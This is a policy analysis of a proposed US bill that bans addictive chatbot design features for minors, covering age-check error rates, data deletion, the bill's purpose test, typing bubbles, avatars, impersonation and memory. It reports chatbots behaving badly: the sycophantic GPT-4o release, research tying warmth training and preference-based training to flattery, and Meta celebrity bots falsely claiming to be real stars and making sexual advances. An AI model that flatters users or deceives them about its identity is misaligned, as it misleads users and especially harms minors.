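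Companies can estimate a user's age from behaviour without first asking the user for anything. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company's system estimates whether an account belongs to a minor using signals that may include the general topics the user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI admits that the predictions are imperfect but gives no error rate there, so outsiders cannot tell how many minors the system misses.

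Under ITIF's proposal, a parent would mark a child's account when setting up the device, and the operating system would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage. The chatbot company would not need to collect any more personal information. The method fails if the parent never marks the account or the child borrows another phone. Laboratory tests cannot measure how often this would happen, because it depends more on what families do than on the software.

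### One million users

NIST's results can be used to estimate how many people a face check would misjudge. Hanaoka and colleagues update their report as companies submit new algorithms. For the August 2025 version, they tested the algorithms on photographs from immigration offices. With the pass mark set at an estimated age of 25, the newest algorithm from Yoti, a British age-assurance company, wrongly passed 1.0% of 14-year-olds, 1.7% of 15-year-olds, 3.9% of 16-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds. It also failed 9.2% of adults.

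If a chatbot had 100,000 users divided equally among the ages from 14 to 17 and 900,000 spread evenly from 18 to 71, about 3,300 of the minors would pass as adults, since the four rates for minors average 3.3%. The system would also fail 82,800 adults. They would make up 46% of everyone who failed, because the chatbot has so many more adult users than minors.

The same calculation with other algorithms, or with a higher pass mark, gives quite different results:

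| Algorithm and pass mark | Minors who pass as adults | Adults who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yoti, 25 | 3,300 | 82,800 |
| Yoti, 28 | 900 | 136,800 |
| Idemia, 25 | 800 | 126,000 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu, 25 | 38,700 | 43,200 |

Raising Yoti's pass mark from 25 to 28 would keep out about 2,400 more minors and inconvenience 54,000 more adults. Most of the adults who fail are in their late teens or twenties, so the share failing would be higher than in the table for a chatbot popular with students. Adults who fail would then need a document, and if 9% of the 82,800 had none, about 7,500 would be limited to the restricted version.

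Companies report better figures. Yoti's own tests show only 6 in 1,000 people aged 13 to 17 passing as over 21, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti confirms compliance for MyFace liveness tool with iBeta PAD retests*. At that rate, 600 of the 100,000 minors would get through. Yoti has an interest in the result, but photo quality explains at least part of the gap between its figures and NIST's. As Educated Guesswork explains, NIST uses small, low-resolution photographs, while modern phones take sharp ones, and independent tests in Australia came closer to Yoti's figures than to NIST's. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* also reports falling error rates among the algorithms that companies submitted by May 2026.

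The averages hide large differences between groups. In NIST's test, Yoti's algorithm passed 11% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa but only about 1% of 17-year-old boys born there. POST, the British Parliament's science research office, also says error rates are consistently higher for female faces. If girls pass more easily, a ban that relies on face checks will protect them less.

None of these tests includes a teenager trying to cheat. NIST did not measure the effect of disguises or make-up, and a single face check cannot show who uses the account afterwards.

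New York has proposed limits on such errors under its SAFE for Kids Act. Educated Guesswork lists the proposed maximum rates: 2% for ages 14 and 15, 8% for age 16 and 15% for age 17, with tighter limits for younger children. Yoti's NIST results would meet all the limits for ages 14 and up. Balint's bill sets no such limit. Under it, the company would have made the banned features available to each of the 3,300 minors who passed, however good its software was.

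### What companies do now

OpenAI was introducing age prediction in ChatGPT by January 2026, when it described the method in *Our approach to age prediction*. If an account appears to belong to a minor, the system moves it to a version named ChatGPT for Teens. It also chooses the safer version when the signals are unclear, TechRound reported. An adult misclassified as a minor can verify their age with a selfie or identity document through Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI then stops predicting the account's age, so age prediction will not detect a child who later uses a parent's verified account.

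ChatGPT for Teens would not satisfy the bill as it stands. OpenAI mostly restricts content there, such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and unhealthy dieting. According to TechRound, parents can manage features including memory, but the bill would ban memory for minors even with parental approval.

Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company first predicts age from signals such as log-in information and activity on the platform, then asks users who say they are adults for a selfie, and asks for identity documents if the selfie leaves doubt. It initially ran these checks only on American accounts, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted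 to US* (2025). Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the company, praised the decision to end the chats in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, saying that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company take responsibility in this way.

Meta blocks teenagers from using its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to ITIF. The bill makes no exception for parental approval, so Meta would have to remove the listed features from any character a teenager could access.

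### Deletion within 24 hours

Persona deletes selfies and identity documents within seven days of a ChatGPT age check, so it would have to delete them much sooner. This should not be difficult, since Yoti (2025) says it deletes each image as soon as it has estimated the age. Another company, Incode, released a tool in July 2026 that makes the estimate on the user's own device (McConvey, 2026, *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device*).

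It is harder to say whether the bill's deletion rule covers the result of an age check. OpenAI, for example, keeps the date of birth or age estimate that Persona sends back. If the rule covers this result, a company would have to delete it within a day and then ask the user to prove his age again. A more sensible reading would let the company keep only a note that the user is an adult, since the note is a conclusion, not collected data. A note that a user is a minor would go out of date on his eighteenth birthday, and a company that had deleted his date of birth would not know when that was.

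The deletion rule is hard to apply to prediction from behaviour, which relies on a record of how someone uses the service over time. The rule covers data that a company has "collected through" its age checks. A company could argue that it collected chat logs and log-in times in order to run the chatbot, and may therefore keep them. That is probably the better reading, but it would oddly require the company to delete a selfie within a day while letting it keep months of conversations that it searches for signs of youth. If a court instead applied the rule to everything the company used for a prediction, the company would have to delete a user's history within 24 hours of each review. That would make it very hard to revise predictions as new signals come in, as OpenAI's system can. A third possibility is that prediction is not "verification" at all, in which case neither the deletion rule nor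 the limit on collection would apply to it.

Deletion also makes it harder for a company to defend itself later. If the Attorney General asked after a year why a 15-year-old had been able to use a banned feature, the company could produce test results for the software and, if it was allowed to keep them, the date and outcome of his age check. But the selfie would be gone, so nobody could establish whether the software had made an understandable mistake or the boy had held up a photograph of his older brother. In Colorado, the answer might decide whether the company had wilfully disregarded his age. Under Balint's bill, the company would be liable either way, unless a court read a defence of honest mistake into the law.

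## How the bill defines an addictive design feature

A company that mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult breaks the ban only if the chatbot the teenager uses has an addictive design feature. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines such a feature as an element of a chatbot "designed for the purpose of" mimicking human behaviour, building or engaging in an emotional relationship with the user, or ensuring that the user continues to use the chatbot. The definition includes six examples, from typing bubbles to the impersonation of a real person.

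### One purpose is enough

Because the drafters joined the three purposes with "or", an element designed for any one of them counts. This matters most for mimicry, which need not have anything to do with addiction. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new ChatGPT voice that sighed and paused to take breaths, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Software has no need to breathe, so the pauses are presumably there to make it sound like a person. That would be enough under the bill, even if the voice did not keep anyone on ChatGPT a minute longer. (It may well have done. When outside testers finished with it, some told the chatbot "I'll miss you.")

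Taken literally, the mimicry purpose could cover every chatbot. A language model learns by imitating human writing, and a chatbot that replies "I'm sorry to hear that" is mimicking human behaviour. But the ban applies to a chatbot "with addictive design features", which would be an odd phrase if all chatbots had them. A court would probably require something beyond ordinary conversation, though the text offers little guidance on how much more. A company could also point out that the bill's findings describe emotional relationships and keeping users on the application as problems, but never mention mimicry.

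Continued use is a broad purpose too, since most product improvements, such as fixing a bug that drives people away, are partly meant to keep customers. The two-page outline from Rep. Becca Balint's office has slightly different wording, "keeping the user returning to the chatbot", which suggests daily habits, while the bill's own phrase also covers a single long sitting.

### Purpose and effect

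Under the general definition, whether an element counts as an addictive design feature depends on why the company built it. The Attorney General would not have to prove that a child was addicted, or even that the feature can addict anybody. Nobody has run a long trial of these features on minors, so the ban would be far easier to enforce than one that required proof of harm.

The press release from the Office of Rep. Becca Balint describes the bill differently, as a ban on features "known to increase addiction, unhealthy emotional attachment, and compulsive use", and IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) repeated the phrase almost word for word. That wording would allow a company to defend its typing bubble by pointing out that nobody knows whether typing bubbles increase addiction, but the bill's actual text would not.

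Because of the purpose test, the general definition also doesn't cover features that hook teenagers by accident, however much harm they do. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a children's advocacy group, would cover features "reasonably likely to cause" harms such as compulsive use, whatever their purpose. But enforcing it would require evidence about effects, which is scarce for minors. Balint's approach avoids the need for that evidence, but would ban some imitation that may be harmless.

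### Whether a listed feature always counts

The word "including" leaves the list open, so a feature that is not on it can still fall under the ban. The bill is less clear about whether a listed feature always does. On a strict reading, a typing bubble is an addictive design feature whatever the company's reason for showing it. On a conditional reading, it counts only if the company designed it for one of the three purposes.

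Suppose a homework tutor takes eight seconds to answer, and its developer shows three pulsing dots so that pupils don't think it has crashed. On the strict reading, the developer has broken the law. On the conditional reading, he can reply that the dots only show that the system is working. This is a good answer, but the Attorney General could ask why he didn't use a progress bar, which would have shown the same thing. People know the dots from messaging apps, where they mean somebody is typing. So the developer might lose even on the conditional reading, unless he could show that he had copied the dots without much thought or had another reason to prefer them.

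The grammar supports the conditional reading, because the examples illustrate a phrase that already contains the purpose requirement. *Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001) is a loose precedent. It concerned a gambling law in which Congress had put a tax provision after the word "including", although the provision did not fit the general description before that word. The Supreme Court called the provision a bad example and gave it no effect.

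The best argument for the strict reading is the two-hour example. A company can have the same purpose in keeping a conversation going for 119 minutes, so a precise limit makes little sense as an illustration of purpose. The limit looks like a rule that the drafters expected companies to follow. The list would also save the Attorney General little work if he still had to prove the purpose of each feature on it, such as a typing bubble.

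Courts seem somewhat more likely to adopt the conditional reading. A cautious company would still follow the strict one where that takes little work, for example by replacing three dots with a progress bar.

### How to prove a purpose

Technology companies often write down why they build things, and sometimes they publish their reasons. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta developed the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. "We define our goal as improving user engagement breadth and depth," they write. Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much they use them when they do.

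The team trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. They used these predictions, along with predictions of thumbs-up reactions, to help select the replies the chatbot would learn from. They then ran A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen groups of users behave when given different versions of a product. Over seven days, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Work like this would give the Attorney General very strong evidence that a company had designed a model for continued use.

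The model in Meta's paper could decide by itself to send a picture during a chat, and Nie and colleagues explain that the pictures were meant to increase engagement. This connects the goal to a particular feature, so it is stronger evidence than a general wish for more engagement, which would not show why anyone added a given feature.

Other cases are more ambiguous. According to *SAGE* (2026), Slingshot AI tests different instructions for Ash, its mental health chatbot, on real users. It first excludes any version that does worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correcting. It then picks the remaining version that most increases the share of users who return the next day. Read literally, this is designing for continued use. But a person in distress may come back because the chatbot helped, and the company may be using the return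 rate as a rough measure of that. The bill does not distinguish whether users return because the chatbot helps them or because they are hooked.

OpenAI could defend itself by citing its blog post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*, in which it wrote, "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT." The Attorney General could respond with the newspaper reports summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase its daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder also reported that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Turley. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can want people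 to come back every day without wanting them to stay long, but the bill covers both how often people return and how long they stay.

Most features have more than one purpose, and the bill does not say whether "the purpose" means the only purpose, the main one or any one of several. If any one is enough, a single email that recommends a feature because it is "good for retention" could decide a case. If it has to be the main one, a company with a plausible practical reason for the feature would often win.

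### Warmth and flattery

A company could make a weak argument that a chatbot's tone is not an "element" because it comes from training, unlike a typing bubble, which a programmer adds on purpose. But two of the bill's own examples, impersonating someone and maintaining a long conversation, are also things a chatbot does rather than parts of it. Developers can also adjust tone, as Kirk and colleagues did in their British trial.

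Companies can train a model to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on them. The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on average and 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad. They were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief. Training three of the models on cold replies did not have this effect, so the warmth was probably responsible. If a company trained a chatbot this way to build a bond with teenagers, its tone would be an addictive design feature under a sensible reading of the bill.

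The definition is harder to apply to warmth or flattery that nobody asked for. In the later stages of training, developers usually have a model write answers to many prompts, score them, and adjust the model towards those that score well. If the scores depend partly on what people like, and people like agreement, the model learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that, to a first approximation, this happens when answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average score than answers that don't. People do seem to like agreement. In an experiment reported in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants preferred flattering models even when the advice was bad.

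OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional score. This and other changes had probably weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI said it had not intended the result. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release. By that account, the flattery was an accident, so the purpose test would not cover it.

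But some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, and the company went ahead because users who tried the model liked it. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, the company overruled the team responsible for tone when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. A company that knows its model is flattering and keeps it for that reason has made a design choice, even if it never set out to build a flattering model. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states, which sued in October, go further and allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust.

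Recent research suggests that user approval is only part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. In the collection with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, but it also depended on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to an open rating website favoured agreement by 23 points, while paid annotators in a study of diverse values leaned slightly against it.

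*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from before and after this later training. Even models that hadn't had the later training shifted towards a wrong answer that the user had suggested in the question. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected came largely from the later training. A company could therefore truthfully say that some of its chatbot's deference came from the human writing the chatbot first learned from, and that the company designed at most the rest.

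Two chatbots could speak to a teenager in the same warm way, one because its maker rewarded answers that users rated highly and the other because its maker rewarded answers that kept users talking. Under the bill, the case against the second would be much stronger, even though the teenager would notice no difference.

### Features missing from the list

Several well-known ways of keeping or attaching users are not among the six examples. The general test would cover most of them:

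- **Push notifications.** An alert that says "Luna misses you" is there to bring the user back, so it serves continued use. A company might object that the alert belongs to the app and not to the chatbot. Sen. Markey's office's *Youth AI Privacy Act One Pager* avoids that argument by naming push alerts. An alert that a long task has finished should be safe.
- **Unprompted messages.** A character that writes first, to ask how an exam went, is imitating a friend and restarting the conversation. Sending a reminder that the user asked for is different, since its purpose is to remind him.
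- **Rewards for daily use.** Points for logging in every day clearly serve continued use. So does a companion that becomes sad or distant when the user skips a day, an example from ITIF. But ITIF also describes a good use of rewards, an educational companion that celebrates an A on a test, and the bill might ban that too, because celebrating is human behaviour. ITIF would let parents decide, on the grounds that what is addictive for one child may be valuable for another.
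- **Romantic role-play.** A virtual boyfriend is the clearest case of "engaging in an emotional relationship", and those words cover a chatbot that merely responds to a user's advances. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, though people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be likelier to send one. Helping a pupil to write a love story would normally fall outside the test, because the relationship is between the characters.
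- **Flattery.** This is the likeliest to escape. The Attorney General would need evidence that the company wanted it, or at least kept it because it brought users back, and many companies could plausibly say that they had been trying to get rid of it.

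## Typing bubbles, avatars and the impersonation of real people

Typing bubbles, avatars and the impersonation of real people are the examples on the bill's list that make a chatbot seem human. Unlike flattery, which a company can say its chatbot picked up by accident, an avatar has to be added deliberately. A chatbot can answer questions without any of these three features, so most companies could remove them easily. How much that would help minors depends on whether the features make people dependent or only make the chatbot seem more like a person.

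### Why people respond to human-like cues

The usual explanation is social response theory, which dates from the 1990s. As Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues explain in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (2022), the theory holds that people automatically respond to a machine's social cues as they would to a person's. Even a name tag can trigger this response. Researchers often measure the result as "social presence", a feeling of human warmth and contact, by asking people how much they agree with statements about it.

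A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond, such as a fan's with a singer who has never heard of him. Unlike the singer, a chatbot replies, so the bond may feel mutual to the user. Loneliness may make this more likely. Jayathilake and Ma's *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) uses a theory that people see human qualities in machines partly because they want company. If so, a lonely teenager could come to see a chatbot as a friend even if its interface is only a plain text box.

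These theories offer little guidance on which cues matter most. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. They told participants that it was a chatbot and instructed it not to pretend to be human. Nearly 68% still found it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% the speed of the replies. The bill's list doesn't include conversational flow, so a chatbot without any of the listed features would still strike many people as humanlike.

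Humanlike cues can also backfire. In *CompanionSim* (2026), chatbots that claimed to have relationships or human qualities of their own seemed less human, especially to some groups of users. Frequent AI users in the study saw AI as more humanlike, so familiarity does not reliably weaken the tendency to see it that way.

### Typing bubbles

When a chatbot shows the three pulsing dots familiar from messaging apps, nobody is typing. The program usually displays them from when the user presses "send" until the answer begins to appear.

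The wait for a chatbot's answer may be real, because a language model has to process the conversation before it can produce the first word, and a model that reasons at length can take 20 seconds or more. But a company can also add a delay on purpose. Some companies did this with older chatbots, which could reply in a fraction of a second. The airline Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it answered too fast, according to Gnewuch and colleagues. For an experiment in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) built a chat program that held back a language model's answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed.

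The bill lists "showing typing bubbles," which includes dots that truthfully signal a wait. It does not mention delays, so an unnecessary three-second pause with a blank screen is not on the list. The pause could still fall under the general definition if the company added it to mimic a person. The Youth AI Privacy Act would also ban typing bubbles.

A company that didn't want a progress bar could comply by showing the word "Searching" or a blinking cursor. Text that appears word by word looks a little like fast typing, but it usually shows the answer as the model produces it, so the company would have a good defence. But the replacement might be no less persuasive than the dots. Tan and colleagues describe earlier research in which the message "Analyzing your request..." increased users' trust.

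Few experiments have tested typing dots themselves. *The Chatbot is typing* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) reported preliminary results from an online experiment in which animated dots increased social presence, but only for people new to chatbots. In *From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025), 214 students watched a recording of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot that replied at once, after 5 seconds or after 20, with or without dots. The dots made no significant difference to satisfaction at the two shorter waits. At 20 seconds they raised it from 4.40 to 5.45 on a seven-point scale, apparently because the chatbot felt more like a person. That is a large effect, but the students only watched the conversation, and satisfaction with a hotel booking is very different from attachment to a chatbot.

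Experiments on delays have had mixed results. In the 2022 study by Gnewuch and colleagues, 202 adults asked a chatbot about mobile phone plans. Delaying its replies by an average of 2.3 seconds raised social presence by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale among people who had never used a chatbot, but lowered it by 0.51 points among those who had. Most American teenagers now use chatbots, so the second result probably applies better to them. Tan and colleagues gave 240 adults writing and advice tasks and found that those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds did (about 6.1 against 5.8 out of 7). The length of the wait did not significantly affect how many prompts they sent.

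The effect of a typing bubble may depend on the chatbot's other humanlike cues. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes experiments in which cues such as dots, delays and emoticons made a chatbot seem less human when used alone. They made it seem more human only when combined with other cues, such as a human name or small talk. A bubble might therefore make a virtual boyfriend seem more human without having that effect on a homework helper.

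### Avatars

An avatar is the picture or figure that represents a chatbot on the screen. The same chatbot can have a still icon next to each message or an animated character that moves as it speaks. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that captures the sound from a commercial voice chatbot and uses it to animate a 2D or 3D figure. Open-source tools can already do something similar, so a teenager could add a face to a chatbot that comes without one. The bill might not cover the maker of such a tool, who supplies an avatar but no chatbot.

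Companies use avatars partly because users need some way to tell characters apart in an app with thousands of them. An avatar can also make asking for information feel more like meeting somebody, which may bring users back.

The bill gives "providing avatars" as an example but does not define the phrase. Read strictly, it covers a cartoon owl in a maths app, and also a video game character whose lines come from a language model, because the character's body is an avatar. The maths app could replace the owl with a company logo or a text label. The game's developer would probably have to go back to scripted lines for minors, since most games need characters with bodies. On the more lenient reading, the maths app's developer could argue that the owl is only decoration, but that would be difficult if the owl waves and looks sad when the pupil leaves.

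The bill's examples do not include voice, though its general definition could still cover a chatbot with a human-like voice. OpenAI has acknowledged that such a voice could promote emotional attachment in some users, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effect of voice on dependence, so the omission may matter less than it seems, but nobody has run a comparable trial of avatars.

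Small cues had a small effect in a second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people. Some participants used a chatbot with a human emoji as its icon, a name such as Alex, an informal tone and replies that varied in speed and length, while others used one with a robot emoji and a neutral, steady manner. Participants rated the first chatbot 0.20 points more human on a five-point scale, or 0.39 points if it also made warm conversation. They were more engaged with the most humanlike version, by a quarter of a standard deviation. But in a game where they could entrust points to the chatbot, they gave that version no more than they gave the most machine-like one. Because the researchers changed several features together, the experiment cannot isolate the icon's effect.

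Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, tested more elaborate avatars on 576 Americans. Participants talked about sustainability for at least five minutes with a voiced beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman, or typed to a text chatbot. A control group had no conversation. In each of four product categories, everyone then chose between options with more and less packaging. Those who had talked to an avatar made the sustainable choice 0.4 to 0.6 more times out of four than those who had used the text chatbot. The text chatbot group did no better than the control group.

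This is good evidence that an avatar with a voice can influence people more than text in a short conversation. It doesn't show whether the face or the voice was responsible, because the text chatbot had neither. Ratings of the chatbots' credibility, which included trustworthiness, did not explain the general result. The researchers did not measure attachment or dependence.

Jayathilake and Ma reviewed 35 studies of children and teenagers using chatbots that run on language models. In 20 of them, the children formed social ties with the chatbot, seeing it as, for example, a teacher, a close friend or a parent. In 10, a non-human design such as a penguin, an emu or a cartoon cat encouraged them to see human qualities in it. Replacing a human face with an animal's would therefore not be enough to stop children from seeing a chatbot as human-like. Most of the studies lasted only one or a few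 sessions, and many concerned educational chatbots, so they provide little evidence about dependence.

### Chatbots modelled on real people

A company or user who wants a chatbot to imitate someone usually writes a description of the person, which the app gives the model as instructions at the start of each conversation. Sample lines in the person's style help because a language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. A celebrity needs less description than a private person because the model has already learned from text about the celebrity. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn instructed their simulated Thunberg to appeal to moral example and challenge users without shaming them, and gave it a generated picture and a synthetic voice. They told participants it was a simulation with no connection to the real Thunberg.

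Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025) describes dozens of chatbots that imitated celebrities on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users made many of them with Meta's chatbot-building tool, but a Meta employee made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. During several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real stars and made sexual advances. One imitated Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old actor, and produced a lifelike shirtless picture of him on request.

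Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but the company allowed celebrity characters if they were labelled as parody. Some of these bots had no such label. Meta deleted about a dozen bots shortly before the story appeared. It said that its tools should not have produced the intimate pictures or any pictures of child celebrities, and blamed the lingerie images on poor enforcement of its policies.

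The best-known cases at Character.AI involve dead children. In 2024 the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* reported that users had made bots of the British teenagers Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16 by two other teenagers. Futurism's *Insult to Injury* reported that the family of Jennifer Crecente, whom an ex-boyfriend murdered in 2006, found a bot with her name and likeness. In March 2025, while Megan Garcia was suing the company over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, she found that it was hosting a bot of him. Her lawyers then found several more, as Nolan reported in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* (2025). The bots had his name and picture, and the lawyers said that users could also call a bot that used his voice.

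Character.AI's terms of service already banned impersonation. The company removed the bots of Russell, Ghey and Setzer after others pointed them out, and said it was extending a blocklist meant to stop users from creating such characters. A blocklist can include celebrities such as Taylor Swift but not every private person whom classmates might imitate. The company's later decision to end open-ended chats for minors does more to protect them, at least those whom its age checks identify.

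Balint's bill would add a penalty to rules that companies have often failed to enforce. But its purpose test does not specify whose purpose counts. Character.AI could argue that a user designed the Molly Russell bot, against the company's rules. The Attorney General could reply that the company built a tool for imitating people and made the result available to minors. The Attorney General's argument is better, but the drafters could have resolved the question by mentioning user-created characters.

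The impersonation example would not cover the character Setzer talked to, since Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* is fictional. The general wording about emotional relationships probably would cover her.

### A simulated Lincoln

The bill forbids "impersonating a real person, living or dead", with no exception for education, parody or consent. Read strictly, a provider would violate it by offering an app that lets a history class question a simulated Abraham Lincoln about the Emancipation Proclamation, even if the app clearly labels him as a simulation and he stops answering when the lesson ends.

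Even under the conditional reading of the list, the app might not be allowed. Its purpose is to teach history, but it does so by having a machine speak as Lincoln might have spoken, and mimicking human behaviour is one of the three forbidden purposes. The provider's best argument is that "impersonating" implies an attempt to deceive, and no pupil believes she is talking to a man who died in 1865. The word can mean that, but it also describes what a comedian does on stage without deceiving anyone.

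A cautious provider would have the chatbot talk about Lincoln in the third person and quote from his speeches. It could also use a recorded actor with prepared answers, since the bill excludes scripted conversations. General-purpose chatbots would need a similar change, because a pupil can ask ChatGPT to pretend to be Lincoln. Writing an imaginary speech for him should be safe, as long as the chatbot doesn't continue the conversation as Lincoln.

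Existing law on imitation mostly protects the person imitated. State laws on the right of publicity let people control the commercial use of their name and likeness, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford University, told Reuters that Meta's celebrity bots did not seem to qualify for the exception for entirely new work. A celebrity can permit an imitation under these laws, but her permission would make no difference under the bill, because the ban is meant to protect the minor. A narrower rule could ban bots that claim to be the real person or that imitate someone without permission. It would still allow a Lincoln chatbot if it exempted historical figures.

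### Evidence on dependence

No experimental evidence links any of these three features to dependence, in minors or adults. There is some indirect evidence for avatars. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises research by Hu and colleagues, which found that people who see a companion as more human tend to be more attached to it. But attachment could also make a companion seem more human. In *If I Can See You* (2026), an interview study, participants expected a visible body to deepen attachment. One thought it could create a psychological dependency, whereas a voice alone would keep reminding people that they were not talking to a human. These expectations may be wrong, because people don't always predict their own feelings well, and other people's feelings are harder to predict.

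*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) offers a similar hint. Of 45 participants whose attachment to AI had increased, 21 denied having become emotionally attached. Their reasons included the text-only interface and the AI's limited emotional intelligence. They might have answered differently if the AI had had a face, or they might still have denied attachment for another reason.

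The evidence on typing bubbles covers only how human or satisfying they make a chatbot seem, and even that effect often disappears when waits are short or users are experienced. The case for banning them as a cause of addiction is very weak. A fair objection, separate from addiction, is that they are dishonest because they suggest that somebody is typing when nobody is.

The documented harms of impersonation include distress to bereaved families and celebrity bots falsely claiming to be real people, but it is unknown whether a real person's likeness makes a chatbot harder to give up. In the sustainability experiment, the simulated Thunberg and Watson influenced product choices no more than the unnamed woman did, within the precision of the study. A teenager who already adores Taylor Swift might respond quite differently to a bot of her.

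What a chatbot says probably matters more than any of these features. The British trial of relationship-seeking models increased adults' attachment by changing how the model talked. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents rated a chatbot with a friendly, relational style and one that was open about being a machine. They felt much closer to the first (3.62 against 2.83). The style explained about 25% of the variation in closeness that other factors did not account for, but only about 2% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed. A chatbot can apparently feel like a friend without seeming much more human, and removing its avatar and typing bubble would not change that.

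## Memory of earlier conversations

Memory affects what a chatbot says to a particular user, while an avatar or typing bubble mostly affects how it looks. Memory can make a chatbot more useful as well as more personal. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives describes the feature as "storing and using personal information from previous conversations", with no exception for schoolwork, safety or parental consent.

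### How memory works

A language model's internal numbers stay the same from one chat to the next, so it does not learn from its users as they talk to it. It works only from the text that the chatbot program sends it. Each time the user writes a message, the program sends the conversation so far, along with the company's instructions, and the model continues that text.

A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take in. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest windows hold over a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The 38 students in the study used about 34,000 tokens each in two weeks. At that rate, a year of conversation would fit in the largest windows.

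A chatbot normally starts a new chat without any information from earlier ones. A memory feature adds some of that information. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes several versions of this feature in ChatGPT. The first, from April 2024, saved individual facts, mostly when the user asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reviews old chats and summarizes whatever seems useful, without waiting for a request. The 2026 version keeps revising this summary, so a planned trip to Singapore is described as a past one after the date has gone by.

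A program can also look up old passages as needed. Typically it turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the new message, and copies the passages with the closest meaning into the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for past context only when this is likely to improve an answer, and it may also draw on the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail.

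Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has fallen out with her friend Jess and is dreading Thursday's chemistry test. On Thursday she opens a new chat and writes, "It went badly." Without memory, the chatbot can only ask what she means. With memory, the program adds a line to the prompt above her message, such as "User is 15, chemistry test Thursday, argument with Jess". The chatbot replies that it is sorry about the test and asks whether she and Jess have made up. The model is the same in both cases, but the added line makes the second reply sound like a friend's.

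### What the bill's wording covers

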